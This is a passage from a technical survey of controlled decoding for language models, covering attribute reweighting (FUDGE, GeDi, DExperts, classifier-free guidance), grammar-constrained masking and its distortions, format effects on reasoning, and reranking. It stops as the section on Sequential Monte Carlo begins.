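$$p(a\mid x_{\le t})=\sum_{y}p(y\mid x_{\le t})\;p(a\mid x_{\le t},y)$$

There are far too many completions to add up, so practical methods estimate the chance.

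If the chances were exact, choosing one token at a time would lose nothing compared with judging whole texts. When the rule is multiplied out over all $n$ tokens, each denominator cancels the attribute factor of the step before, which leaves

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_{<t},a)=p(x)\,\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(a)}=p(x\mid a)$$

The exact rule would therefore give the same texts with the same frequencies as rejection sampling, without throwing any away.

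Suppose that a review beginning "The soup was delicious" has a 95% chance of turning out positive, and that the chances for "fine", "cold" and "awful" are 60%, 20% and 5%:

| Next token | Ordinary probability | Chance of a positive review | Product | Controlled probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| fine | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.42 |
| cold | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.07 |
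| awful | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.57, the chance of a positive review without any control.

A classifier trained on finished texts judges the words so far as if the text stopped there, so it does not estimate the probability used in the rule. In an experiment by Yang and Klein, for example, GPT-2 had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". Writing "clear" after seven syllables would have placed the rhyme too early. GPT-2 wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. A classifier that only recognises finished rhymes would not have favoured "pretty".

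### Trading variety for control

Many methods raise the chance to a power $\omega$ to make control stronger:

$$p_\omega(x_t)\;\propto\;p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;p(a\mid x_{\le t})^{\omega}$$

In the soup example, this gives:

| Next token | $\omega=0$ | $\omega=1$ | $\omega=2$ | $\omega=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| fine | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| cold | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.02 | <0.001 |
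| awful | 0.10 | 0.01 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Effective number of options | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The last row is the perplexity of the four probabilities. At $\omega=5$ the word choice varies little, and most reviews will call the soup delicious.

If the attribute probabilities were exact, an exponent of 1 would be enough. As long as every finished text either has the attribute or lacks it, the probability at the last token is 1 or 0, so no text without the attribute can be generated. A larger exponent can make up for an attribute model whose estimates are too cautious, but the denominators no longer cancel, so the texts no longer follow $p(x\mid a)$ or any simple variant of it. Yang and Klein keep the exponent at 1 for this reason.

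### FUDGE

FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) estimates the chance that the finished text will have the desired attribute, using a classifier trained on unfinished texts. A labelled text of $n$ tokens gives $n$ training examples: the first token, the first two tokens, and so on, each with the label of the full text. If a positive review begins "The soup was cold", those four words become a positive example. Across many reviews, the classifier learns how often such a beginning leads to a positive review.

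Scoring a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens this way would require 50,000 classifier evaluations per step. FUDGE scores only the 200 tokens to which the language model assigns the highest probabilities and discards the rest. Each new token therefore requires one run of the language model and 200 evaluations of a small recurrent network.

To control several attributes, FUDGE adds their log-probabilities, which is correct if the attributes are independent given the text so far. For couplets, Yang and Klein used separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence. A rule-based program accepted 44% of FUDGE's lines, 21% of those from a GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task, and none from plain GPT-2 or PPLM. It accepted only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines, mainly because it rejected archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes.

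Yang and Klein also repeated the topic test from the PPLM experiments. In a direct comparison, people judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's. They rated fluency at 4.16 out of 5 for FUDGE and 4.05 for PPLM. PPLM ran without reranking in this comparison, and took a few hours to generate 420 texts, while FUDGE took 15 minutes to generate the same number.

The experiment included a cruder form of reweighting that added a fixed amount to the logit of every word on the topic list. It often repeated the listed words, and people rated its fluency at only 2.50. Its perplexity was lower than that of plain GPT-2 (33.8 compared with 37.1), so perplexity did not reveal the problem. FUDGE did better because its classifier predicts whether a listed word will appear later. In a text about space, it wrote "a mysterious ship" before the listed word "Earth", although "ship"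 was not on the list.

FUDGE had a small effect on formality. When a model translated casual Spanish conversations into English, FUDGE raised the average formality score from 0.41 to 0.48 without changing the translation's accuracy. Rewriting the translations with a separate model raised formality to 0.97 but lost much of the meaning, with the BLEU score falling from 22.0 to 9.6.

### Learned value functions

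Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, extend this approach from yes-or-no attributes to any numerical reward $r$ for a finished text, such as a rating for helpfulness. Their value function is the average reward that the text will get if the uncontrolled model writes the rest:

$$V(x_{\le t})=\mathbb E_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x_{\le t})}\big[r(x_{\le t},y)\big]$$

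At each step, they look for new probabilities $\pi$ that raise the expected value but stay close to the ordinary ones. This means maximising

$$\lambda\sum_w \pi(w)\,V(x_{<t},w)\;-\;\sum_w\pi(w)\ln\frac{\pi(w)}{p(w\mid x_{<t})}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence, which PPLM also uses as a penalty. The unique solution is

$$\pi(w)\;\propto\;p(w\mid x_{<t})\;e^{\lambda V(x_{<t},w)}$$

If the reward is 1 for a positive review and 0 otherwise, $V$ is the same chance as in the exact rule, but it now appears in the exponent. With $\lambda=5$, the soup probabilities become 0.80, 0.19, 0.01 and less than 0.01. The two rules differ most for tokens with no chance of leading to a positive review. The exact rule multiplies their probabilities by zero, while this rule multiplies them by $e^0=1$, so they become less likely only because other tokens get larger factors. Mudgal and colleagues also mention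 the logarithm of a classifier's probability as a possible reward. With that reward and $\lambda=1$, the two rules agree at the last token.

Mudgal and colleagues train the value function in two ways. One follows FUDGE, in which the language model writes complete texts and the network learns to predict the final reward from every point in each text. They prove that, under certain conditions, this training converges to a stationary point of the loss for the true value function. The proof assumes that the language model wrote the training texts, because the chance in the exact rule depends on what writes the rest of the text. People who begin a review with a complaint may go on to praise the restaurant more or less often than GPT-2 does, so a classifier trained on human reviews can be wrong about GPT-2's. Yang and Klein met this condition for their couplet and topic classifiers by training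 them on ten million texts written by GPT-2.

The other way works with existing texts from any source. As in RE-Control, the network learns the actual reward at the last token. At every earlier token, its target is the average of its own predictions one token later,

$$\sum_w p(w\mid x_{\le t})\,V(x_{\le t},w)$$

During generation, either version takes one run of the language model and one of the value network per token.

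The value function can also choose among short passages. The model generates $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens each, the software keeps the one with the highest value, and the process repeats. This needed up to ten times fewer samples than reranking complete texts to reach the same reward, and a user could start reading after the first $M$ tokens. The experiments, on reply length, helpfulness and summaries, used a small version of Google's PaLM 2 both as the language model and as the basis for the value network.

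### GeDi

GeDi, a method from 2020, avoids running a classifier for every candidate. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, start from a small language model trained with control codes, as CTRL was. They run it twice on the same text, once with the code $c$ for the wanted attribute and once with the code $\bar c$ for its opposite. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If both codes are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule turns the two probabilities into a chance:

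$$p(c\mid x_{\le t})=\frac{p(x_{\le t}\mid c)}{p(x_{\le t}\mid c)+p(x_{\le t}\mid\bar c)}$$

Suppose "The soup was" is equally probable under both codes. If "delicious" has a probability of 0.19 after the positive code and 0.01 after the negative one, the chance that the text is positive with that word added is 0.19/0.20 = 0.95. If the small model learned from film reviews, it may also give "cinematic" a high probability after both codes. If that probability is 0.03 after each code, the chance is 0.5, so the bias towards films cancels out. Contrastive prefixes use the same cancellation during training.

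For each token, GeDi runs the large model once and the small model twice. Using a model with 345 million weights to guide GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion, increased the time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds. PPLM took 3.116 seconds per token.

Krause and colleagues tested whether sentiment learned from film reviews carries over to fiction. The models continued the openings of 50 book chapters, and people rated how positive the results were from 1 to 5:

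| Method | Positive target | Negative target |
|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 3.85 | 1.85 |
| PPLM | 3.53 | 2.62 |
| CTRL | 2.86 | 2.90 |

Plain GPT-2 XL scored 3.18. CTRL's rating codes had no visible effect outside reviews, and about 30% of its texts resembled Amazon reviews. When the small film-review model generated text by itself after the positive code, 55% of the results resembled film reviews, compared with 2% when it guided GPT-2 XL. The small model therefore worked better as a source of contrast for GPT-2 XL than for generating text by itself.

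These results depend on a very strong setting. GeDi raises the chance to the power of 30 and discards many tokens with a low chance. In the soup example, an exponent of 30 would give "delicious" a probability above 0.99999. In practice the effect is weaker, because GeDi averages the log-probabilities over the length of the text, so each new token moves the estimated chance less as the text grows. Krause and colleagues always picked the most probable token, so variety came only from the different openings.

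### DExperts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two small language models without turning their probabilities into a chance. They fine-tune one, the expert, on texts with the wanted attribute, and the other, the anti-expert, on texts with the opposite attribute. The method adds the difference between their logits to the logits $z$ of the large model:

$$\tilde p=\operatorname{softmax}\big(z+\alpha\,(z^{+}-z^{-})\big),\qquad\text{or}\qquad \tilde p(w)\;\propto\;p(w)\left(\frac{p^{+}(w)}{p^{-}(w)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

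Like GeDi, DExperts takes one run of the large model and two of small models, but it differs in how strongly it weights the same evidence. If the expert and anti-expert were perfect, the ratio $p^+/p^-$ would be proportional to the odds of a positive review, $q/(1-q)$, where $q$ is the chance of one. For the four soup words, the odds are 19, 1.5, 0.25 and about 0.05. With $\alpha=1$, the words' probabilities become 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 and less than 0.001. Because odds have no upper limit while a chance can't exceed 1, DExperts controls more strongly than the exact rule even before a developer raises $\alpha$.

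Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, two kinds of openings. After neutral openings the plain model wrote about as many positive as negative texts, and after negative ones it wrote only negative texts. The target was positive sentiment:

| Method | Positive after neutral openings | Positive after negative openings | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
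| PPLM | 52.7% | 8.7% | 142.1 |
| CTRL | 61.8% | 18.9% | 43.8 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.4 |
| Expert alone | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.3 |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 |

The classifier that scored the outputs in this table was trained on the same film reviews as the expert and anti-expert, which gives DExperts an advantage. But human ratings mostly supported the ranking. When the task was to turn positive openings negative, people preferred DExperts to the plain model, PPLM and CTRL in at least 62% of comparisons. GeDi came close on sentiment, but people found its text less fluent.

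The expert alone did best after negative openings because it tends to turn every text into a film review. DExperts keeps the large model's probabilities in the product, so its text stays closer to the subject of the opening but is less likely to reverse the opening's mood.

Both small models, the expert and the anti-expert, contribute. Without the expert, steering away from negative sentiment produced positive text in 60.7% of cases after neutral openings and 4.4% after negative ones. Text can avoid being negative without being positive. The anti-expert alone worked better against toxicity, where the aim is only to avoid something. It reduced the chance that at least one of 25 texts would be toxic from 52.0% to 19.1%, compared with 12.8% for the full method and 21.7% for GeDi.

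Liu and colleagues found that the method needed little data and worked with small models. Fine-tuning for three minutes on about 650 toxic comments reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level. An expert and anti-expert based on the smallest GPT-2 reduced toxicity as much as larger ones, although perplexity was higher. The method also worked on GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, which returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. GPT-3's chance of generating a toxic text fell from 51.5% to 11.1%.

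FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts all date from the time of GPT-2, although researchers re-tested GeDi and DExperts in 2026. Models have become much better at following instructions since GPT-2, which makes it possible to do without separate attribute models.

### Classifier-free guidance

A model that follows instructions already contains an estimate of how well a text fits a prompt. Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, extracts it by running the same model with and without the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a text goes with the prompt $c$ is proportional to $p(x\mid c)/p(x)$. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, apply this to each token and raise it to a power $\gamma$:

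$$\log\hat p(w)=\log p(w\mid x_{<t})+\gamma\big[\log p(w\mid x_{<t},c)-\log p(w\mid x_{<t})\big]+\text{constant}$$

At $\gamma=0$ the prompt has no effect, and $\gamma=1$ is ordinary prompting. Larger values amplify the prompt's effect. If the instruction "Write an enthusiastic review" changed the soup probabilities to exactly 0.50, 0.42, 0.07 and 0.01, then $\gamma=2$ would change them to 0.64, 0.34, 0.02 and less than 0.001. Squaring the chances gives the same probabilities, because $\gamma$ plays the same role as the exponent $\omega$.

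The method needs no training, and a user can control any attribute that a prompt can describe. Each token takes two runs of the full model, which nearly doubles the computation. A developer can also replace the unprompted run with one that uses an unwanted prompt, such as a request for a bored review, and steer the text away from that prompt.

Sanchez and colleagues give an example with GPT4All, an early open chatbot. Without guidance, it explained a data scandal in a neutral tone despite being told to answer enthusiastically. At $\gamma=5$, its answer began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" In a human evaluation, 75% of the preferences were for the version with guidance.

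Guidance had mixed effects on other abilities. At $\gamma=1.5$, the 7-billion-weight LLaMA predicted the last word of a passage correctly 81.3% of the time, up from 73.6%. But its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 56.0% to 52.7%, and three larger LLaMA models lost 1.5 to 2.6 points on the same test. On school mathematics problems, a small amount of guidance raised accuracy and a large amount lowered it, even though the answers still had the right format. Strengthening a prompt's influence therefore doesn't improve the knowledge or reasoning needed to carry it out. Guidance also lowered the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which made the text less varied.

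### Dials for individual attributes

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used the same principle for the sliders in their writing interface. Instead of amplifying the whole prompt, they amplify one phrase at a time. Let $P_0$ be the bare task, such as "Write a short post announcing a campus event", and let $a$ be an instruction such as "Be enthusiastic". The influence of the instruction on a token $w$ is

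$$F_a(w)=\log p(w\mid x_{<t},a,P_0)-\log p(w\mid x_{<t},P_0)$$

For each attribute, the software adds $\lambda_aF_a(w)$ to the log-probability, and then it rescales. A slider sets $\lambda_a$ from 0 to 3, where 1 is the instruction's ordinary strength. Choices that are not a matter of degree, such as the number of paragraphs, stay in the prompt as text. Each token needs one run per slider plus two more, so three sliders take five runs. The software processes these runs in one batch to limit the delay.

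Zhang and colleagues compared these dials with numbers in the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7", using Qwen3-8B. They tested 35 attributes, alone and in groups of two or three, at seven levels. A language model rated how strongly each attribute appeared from 1 to 7. If the text followed the scale perfectly, the rating would rise by one point per level. The average rise was 0.61 for the dials and 0.32 for numbers in the prompt. A second judge gave similar results, which depended on how many attributes were active:

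| Attributes controlled at once | Numbers in the prompt | Dials |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Two | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Three | 0.26 | 0.43 |

The dials kept nearly all their strength with two attributes but lost a good part of it with three. They helped most where prompting barely worked. For anger, for example, the rise per level went from 0.17 to 0.81.

Prompting did better on five attributes: agreeable, friendly, generous, warm and active. For friendliness, the dial reached only 0.10, compared with 0.34 for prompting. Four of the five describe how a chatbot usually writes, so an instruction to be friendly may change the probabilities very little, and the difference would still be small after being multiplied by 3.

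Zhang and colleagues conclude that the dials are better calibrated than prompted scales. Their measurements support the claim that the dials are stronger, but provide less evidence that they are better calibrated. The seven levels were evenly spaced values of $\lambda$ from −10 to 10, 3.33 apart. Intensity stopped rising at about 3.33, the first level above zero, so the top three levels must have looked much alike. The test included no setting between 0 and 3.33, where nearly all of the finished slider's range lies. The judges rated only intensity, so it remains unclear how much the stronger settings harmed fluency.

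In the user study, participants achieved an average of 3.61 out of four target properties with the slider interface and 3.31 with ordinary prompting. The interface also suggested attributes, kept earlier versions and highlighted the words that each control had affected, so the sliders may not account for the whole difference. One participant reported having to try the maximum setting before the ones in between meant anything.

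### Where reweighting fails

Too much weight on the attribute can make almost impossible tokens likely. Suppose the text so far is "The waiter brought us a". Most candidate tokens are neutral in sentiment, so an expert and an anti-expert give them about the same probability. Now take a token that has a probability of one in a million under the large model, but is 100 times as probable under the expert as under the anti-expert. At $\alpha=1$ its probability rises to one in 10,000. At $\alpha=3.2$, the value Liu and colleagues chose for sentiment, its original probability is multiplied by $100^{3.2}$, or about 2.5 million. Its weight is then 2.5, compared with about 1 for all the other tokens together, so its probability after normalization is around 70%.

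Small models often estimate the probabilities of rare words badly, so such ratios can easily be wrong. DExperts therefore considers only tokens to which the large model alone assigns a reasonably high probability. In these experiments, those were the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the total probability. FUDGE's limit of 200 candidates has a similar effect. *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation* (Spangher, Hua and colleagues, 2023) points out that this limit also restricts control, because a token that would suit the attribute may not be among the 200.

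An attribute model guides generation poorly without the language model's own probabilities. In a recent example from outside reweighting, *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) controlled reviews through a small vector chosen only by its scores on a set of classifiers. The vectors scored well, but the texts had the wanted attributes about as often as chance would predict, and many were endless repetitions. Penalizing vectors unlike those from training raised accuracy from about 42% to 57% on one model and 53% on another. In reweighting, $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ plays the role of that penalty, and its influence shrinks as the exponent grows.

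Attribute models also make mistakes on unfinished text, which can steer the language model toward the wrong tokens. When Krause and colleagues used GeDi to reduce toxicity, some texts broke off mid-sentence. The token that ends the text probably scored as safest because any continuation could still become toxic. They fixed this by giving the small model a prior that favored non-toxic text. This raised every token's estimated chance of being non-toxic, so they also had to raise the filter's threshold for discarding tokens.

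Spangher and colleagues used FUDGE's rule to write news articles in which every sentence had a set role, such as main event, background or evaluation. Their classifier identified the role of the current sentence with an F1 score of 0.65, but its predictions quickly got worse for sentences further away. Even so, taking the roles of other sentences into account generally improved control, so uncertain predictions can still be useful if the method doesn't give them too much weight.

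None of these reweighting methods guarantees the attribute. The estimated probability of the attribute is rarely zero for any token, so an unwanted token can still be chosen, and the decoder can't undo that choice later. Reranking can reject a finished text, and a constraint mask can rule tokens out completely, but a mask works only for rules that a program can check during generation.

In practice, the large model and the attribute model usually need the same vocabulary. If the large model writes "delicious" as "del" and "icious" while the expert has a single token for the word, the expert has no matching score for "del". Even if the expert also has a token "del", its probability covers only words that the expert splits in the same way. GeDi and DExperts add or multiply scores token by token, so they fail in such cases. FUDGE likewise requires its classifier to share the language model's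 tokens. Experts built from GPT-2 could control GPT-3 because the two models split text in the same way. For a model with a different vocabulary, a developer has to train new attribute models or use classifier-free guidance, which compares a model only with itself.

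## Hard constraints and sampling of whole sequences

Some attributes are rules that a program can check exactly, such as a requirement that the text be valid JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. Reweighting makes violations rarer, while a constraint mask sets the probability of every token that would break the rule to zero. In the soup example, masking "awful" removes its probability of 0.10, and the probabilities of "delicious", "fine" and "cold" rise to 0.33, 0.44 and 0.22. Generating text under a mask is called constrained decoding.

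### From a grammar to a mask

Suppose a restaurant site wants each review as a record such as `{"dish": "soup", "stars": 4}`, with one to five stars. The developer writes this down as a schema, which lists the fields and their permitted values, or as a grammar, which gives rules for building valid text. The software then works in five steps:

1. Before generation, it compiles the schema or grammar into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as characters arrive. For nested formats, the automaton also keeps a stack of the brackets that the text still has to close.
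2. After each new token, it updates the automaton's state. After `"stars": `, only a digit from 1 to 5 may follow.
3. It finds the tokens that keep the text completable from this state.
4. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
5. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, and the model samples as usual.

If $V_t$ is the set of permitted tokens at step $t$, the masked probabilities are

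$$q(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{Z_t}\ \text{ for } x_t\in V_t,\qquad Z_t=\sum_{w\in V_t}p(w\mid x_{<t})$$

and zero for all other tokens. $Z_t$ is the share of the probability that the mask leaves. If the model gives 0.5 to "4", 0.1 to "5" and 0.4 to the word "four", then $Z_t$ is 0.6, and the masked probabilities are 0.83 for "4" and 0.17 for "5".

The third step is the hard one, because grammars and models divide text differently. A grammar works with symbols such as a number, a string or a comma. A single token may contain the end of one symbol and the start of the next, such as a closing quotation mark with a colon, while a long string takes many tokens. The software has to find the legal tokens in a vocabulary that can exceed 200,000. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) speeds this up by precomputing which sequences of grammar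 symbols a token can produce in each state. The paper also found that other tools often crashed or gave incorrect output, so the guarantee depends on the software. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tested six constrained-decoding systems on 10,000 real schemas and also found gaps.

*WGRAMMAR* (2025) divides the computation into compiling the grammar, tracking the state and creating the mask. Compilation matters most when the grammar changes from request to request, for example when a model gets a new set of tools to call. *XGrammar-2* (2026) reports that its engine compiles such grammars in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for its predecessor, XGrammar.

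Creating a mask can take very little time. On a subset of the database language SQL, *GRID* (2026) measured a median of 3.6 microseconds per token for its own engine and 6.6 for llguidance, an established engine. For comparison, GPT-2 XL took about 60,000 microseconds to generate a token in the GeDi experiments. But the measurements vary widely. *XGrammar-2* reports about 250 microseconds for llguidance on one tool-calling format and over 1,000 on another. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports about 26,000 microseconds per token for XGrammar on JSON schemas and 310,000 on the programming language Java, although *XGrammar-2* describes XGrammar's speed per token as good. In each of these comparisons, the developers of one engine tested its rivals, so it is worth repeating the test with one's own grammar.

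Memory can also be a limit. An engine that stores precomputed masks needs 77 megabytes for a schema with five fields and 1.5 gigabytes for a form with 96, according to *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026). Computing each mask on the GPU when it is needed takes 7 to 18 microseconds and reduces memory use to about a megabyte or less per grammar.

### What a mask guarantees

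A mask guarantees that the text so far can still become valid, but not that the model will finish it. Almost any character may appear inside a quoted string, so the model can keep writing until it reaches the output limit, leaving the string and the record unclosed. In tests reported in *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), masks raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Outputs that reached the limit may account for some of the remaining 7.8%. A schema can prevent this by capping the length of every field, but a cap may also end a sentence halfway through.

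Valid form also doesn't guarantee that the content is true. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models extract facts from texts into given JSON schemas. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.4's output matched the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were correct and 46.9% of its records had no errors. The scoring was strict, since "United States" counted as wrong if the expected value was "American". Even so, the best model's accuracy fell from 83.0% on ordinary text to 23.7% on meeting transcripts. A mask would rarely have prevented these errors, because most wrong values had the right type. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns of the same outcome, "wrong answer, valid schema", in models with fewer than three billion weights.

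Hard constraints cannot control tone either. A mask that blocks "awful" still allows "inedible" and "not worth eating". A schema can require a field that labels the review as positive, but the review itself may still be a complaint.

### How masking distorts probabilities

A mask takes no account of how likely the model is to reach a valid text after each permitted token. Suppose a text begins with token A with a probability of 0.9 and with token B with a probability of 0.1. If the model continued without a mask, 1% of the texts beginning with A would be valid, and all of those beginning with B. Both tokens are permitted, so under the mask the model still begins with A 90% of the time. Among the valid texts of the unmasked model, the share beginning with A is only

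$$\frac{0.9\times0.01}{0.9\times0.01+0.1\times1}=\frac{0.009}{0.109}\approx 8\%$$

After A, the mask forces the model into continuations that it considered very unlikely.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with Mixtral 8x7B. When asked for a string of binary digits ending in 1, the model produced one about 90% of the time. That share fell to 30% under a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit strings beginning with 1. The model chose 0 as its first digit about half the time, after which the mask allowed only 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) points out that masking would produce 00000 half the time, instead of once in 17, if a model assigned equal probability to all 17 accepted strings.

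The distortion also has a simple formula for a whole text. Masking multiplies the probability of a valid text $x$ by the inverse of every $Z_t$ along the way, whereas correct conditioning divides by one number $Z$, the total probability of all valid texts:

$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)}{\prod_t Z_t},\qquad p(x\mid\text{valid})=\frac{p(x)}{Z}$$

If the mask removes 99% of the probability directly after A, valid texts beginning with A become 100 times as probable, while the probability of texts beginning with B doesn't change. Correct conditioning would make both about nine times as probable. The distortion is small if every $Z_t$ is close to 1, so the prompt should also describe the format. Lee and colleagues found that a mask without such a description produced incoherent output.

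Exact sampling would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the finished text will be valid, as in the exact rule for reweighting. Masking in effect sets this chance to 1 for every permitted token. Park and colleagues' remedy, called ASAp, starts from the same values and corrects them:

1. The model writes a text under the mask.
2. The software records how much probability the mask removed at each position.
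3. Working backwards from the end, it computes a new estimate $\tilde c$ of the chance for each beginning of that text:

$$\tilde c(x_{\le t})=\sum_w p(w\mid x_{\le t})\,\tilde c(x_{\le t},w)$$

Forbidden tokens count as 0, and permitted tokens that it has not yet tried count as 1.

4. The model writes the next text with its probabilities multiplied by these estimates, and the process repeats.

If the mask removes 99% of the probability directly after A, sampling one text that begins with A lowers A's estimate from 1 to 0.01. The next text then has only an 8% chance of beginning with A. But if the dead ends lie deep in many different continuations, the software has to find them one at a time. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the exact chances, but on some problems 2,000 samples brought little improvement.

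In tests with Mistral 7B on small programming puzzles, ASAp produced correct programs 38% more often than masking on one set and 73% less often on another. On one puzzle, 1,588 of ASAp's 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 for masking. On another, 69 were correct, compared with 363 for masking. Both methods were still far from the correct distribution on that second puzzle, and masking happened to favour the most likely answer. Even if ASAp converged perfectly, it would only reproduce the model's relative probabilities for valid texts, which helps if the model assigns higher probability to correct programs.

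*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) treats masking and ASAp as two versions of one algorithm. When the model picks a forbidden token, masking goes back one step and ASAp goes back to the start. The paper's method goes back a random distance, usually to a recent token the model was uncertain about. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) samples exactly by discarding invalid texts, and saves work by ruling out beginnings already found to be invalid.

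### Do format constraints harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reason worse when they have to answer in a set format. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K when it answered in ordinary text, but 49.3% when the prompt asked for JSON with given fields. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 48.9%. In these tests, the researchers only requested the format in the prompt and did not enforce it with a mask.

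They also tested JSON mode, which some providers offer to ensure valid JSON, and it did worst on most reasoning tasks. When asked to join the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the answer field before the reason field, so it answered before reasoning. On classification tasks, where the format limits the possible answers, JSON mode often matched or beat ordinary text.

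Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that sells constrained-decoding software. The prompts in the comparison differed, and one JSON-mode prompt included the instruction to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with constrained decoding than without on all three reasoning tasks: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects. The last-letter test has only 150 questions, so four points equal six answers. The rerun is stronger evidence that constraints need not lower scores than that they raise them.

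Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. Six open models averaged 61.5% accuracy in ordinary text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. One likely reason is that models wrote out less of their reasoning. Formatted answers were shorter in 71% of cases, and correct answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. Asking for the typesetting format LaTeX also lowered ratings of writing quality by 5 to 16 points out of 100, and removing the markup before judging made little difference.

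Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format. But when a mask enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics was 59 points lower than in ordinary text. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that with the same prompt and format, a mask cannot make a correct answer less likely. Their proof keeps the reasoning fixed and applies the mask only to the answer $y^*$. As long as the correct answer satisfies the constraint,

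$$q(y^*)=\frac{p(y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t}\;\ge\;p(y^*)$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. This is compatible with the distortion described above. Suppose B is the correct answer. Its probability is 0.1 without a mask and still 0.1 with one, so the mask has done no harm by this measure. Correct conditioning would raise it to 92%, while the mask hands the probability of the invalid texts to wrong answers beginning with A. The proof also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure, though a person or a flexible program might still understand it. And it does not cover a mask that acts while the model is reasoning, as in GPT-5.4 nano's case.

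Their experiments support masking the answer alone. On the last-letter task, models first reasoned freely, then a second model extracted the answer. Masking this second step raised accuracy for all six models in the main comparison, for example from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B. Much of the gain came from requiring exactly four letters, a rule that also excludes some wrong answers. Forcing the reasoning to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6 points.

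The evidence therefore favours letting the model reason first and applying the mask afterwards. When Lee and colleagues had models answer in ordinary text and then reformat the answer in a second pass, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in two. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) does something similar in one pass, letting the model write freely until it produces a trigger token that switches on the mask.

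### Best-of-n reranking

For tone, where no program can judge each token, a developer can rerank whole texts instead. Best-of-n reranking keeps the one of $n$ complete texts that an attribute model or other judge scores highest, so it works only if the model produces the attribute often enough. If each text has it with probability $Z$, the chance that at least one of $n$ texts does is $1-(1-Z)^n$:

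| Share of texts with the attribute | Chance of at least one in 10 texts | Texts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

Reranking $n$ samples can make a given text at most $n$ times as probable as before. This limit is one reason reranking improved control of sentiment more than control of topic in the PPLM experiments.

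Rare attributes are even harder to handle when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose one text in 1,000 has the attribute, and the judge accepts every such text but also wrongly accepts 1% of the others. Among 100,000 texts, it will accept 100 that have the attribute and 999 that don't. Only about 9% of the accepted texts have the attribute, and generating more texts doesn't change that share.

Reranking also wastes computation, because the model finishes every text before the judge scores it, even a review that goes wrong in its first sentence. Mudgal and colleagues reduce this waste by choosing among short passages, but their method keeps only one text at a time. If the passage that scored best turns out to have no good continuation, the method has already discarded the alternatives.

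### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps several partial texts, called particles, and moves computation towards the promising ones. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied it to language models at a cost similar to that of beam search, an older method that keeps the most probable partial texts. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, combine it with masks and with checks that are too slow to run on every possible token. Each particle starts empty with a weight of 1, and the software repeats three steps:

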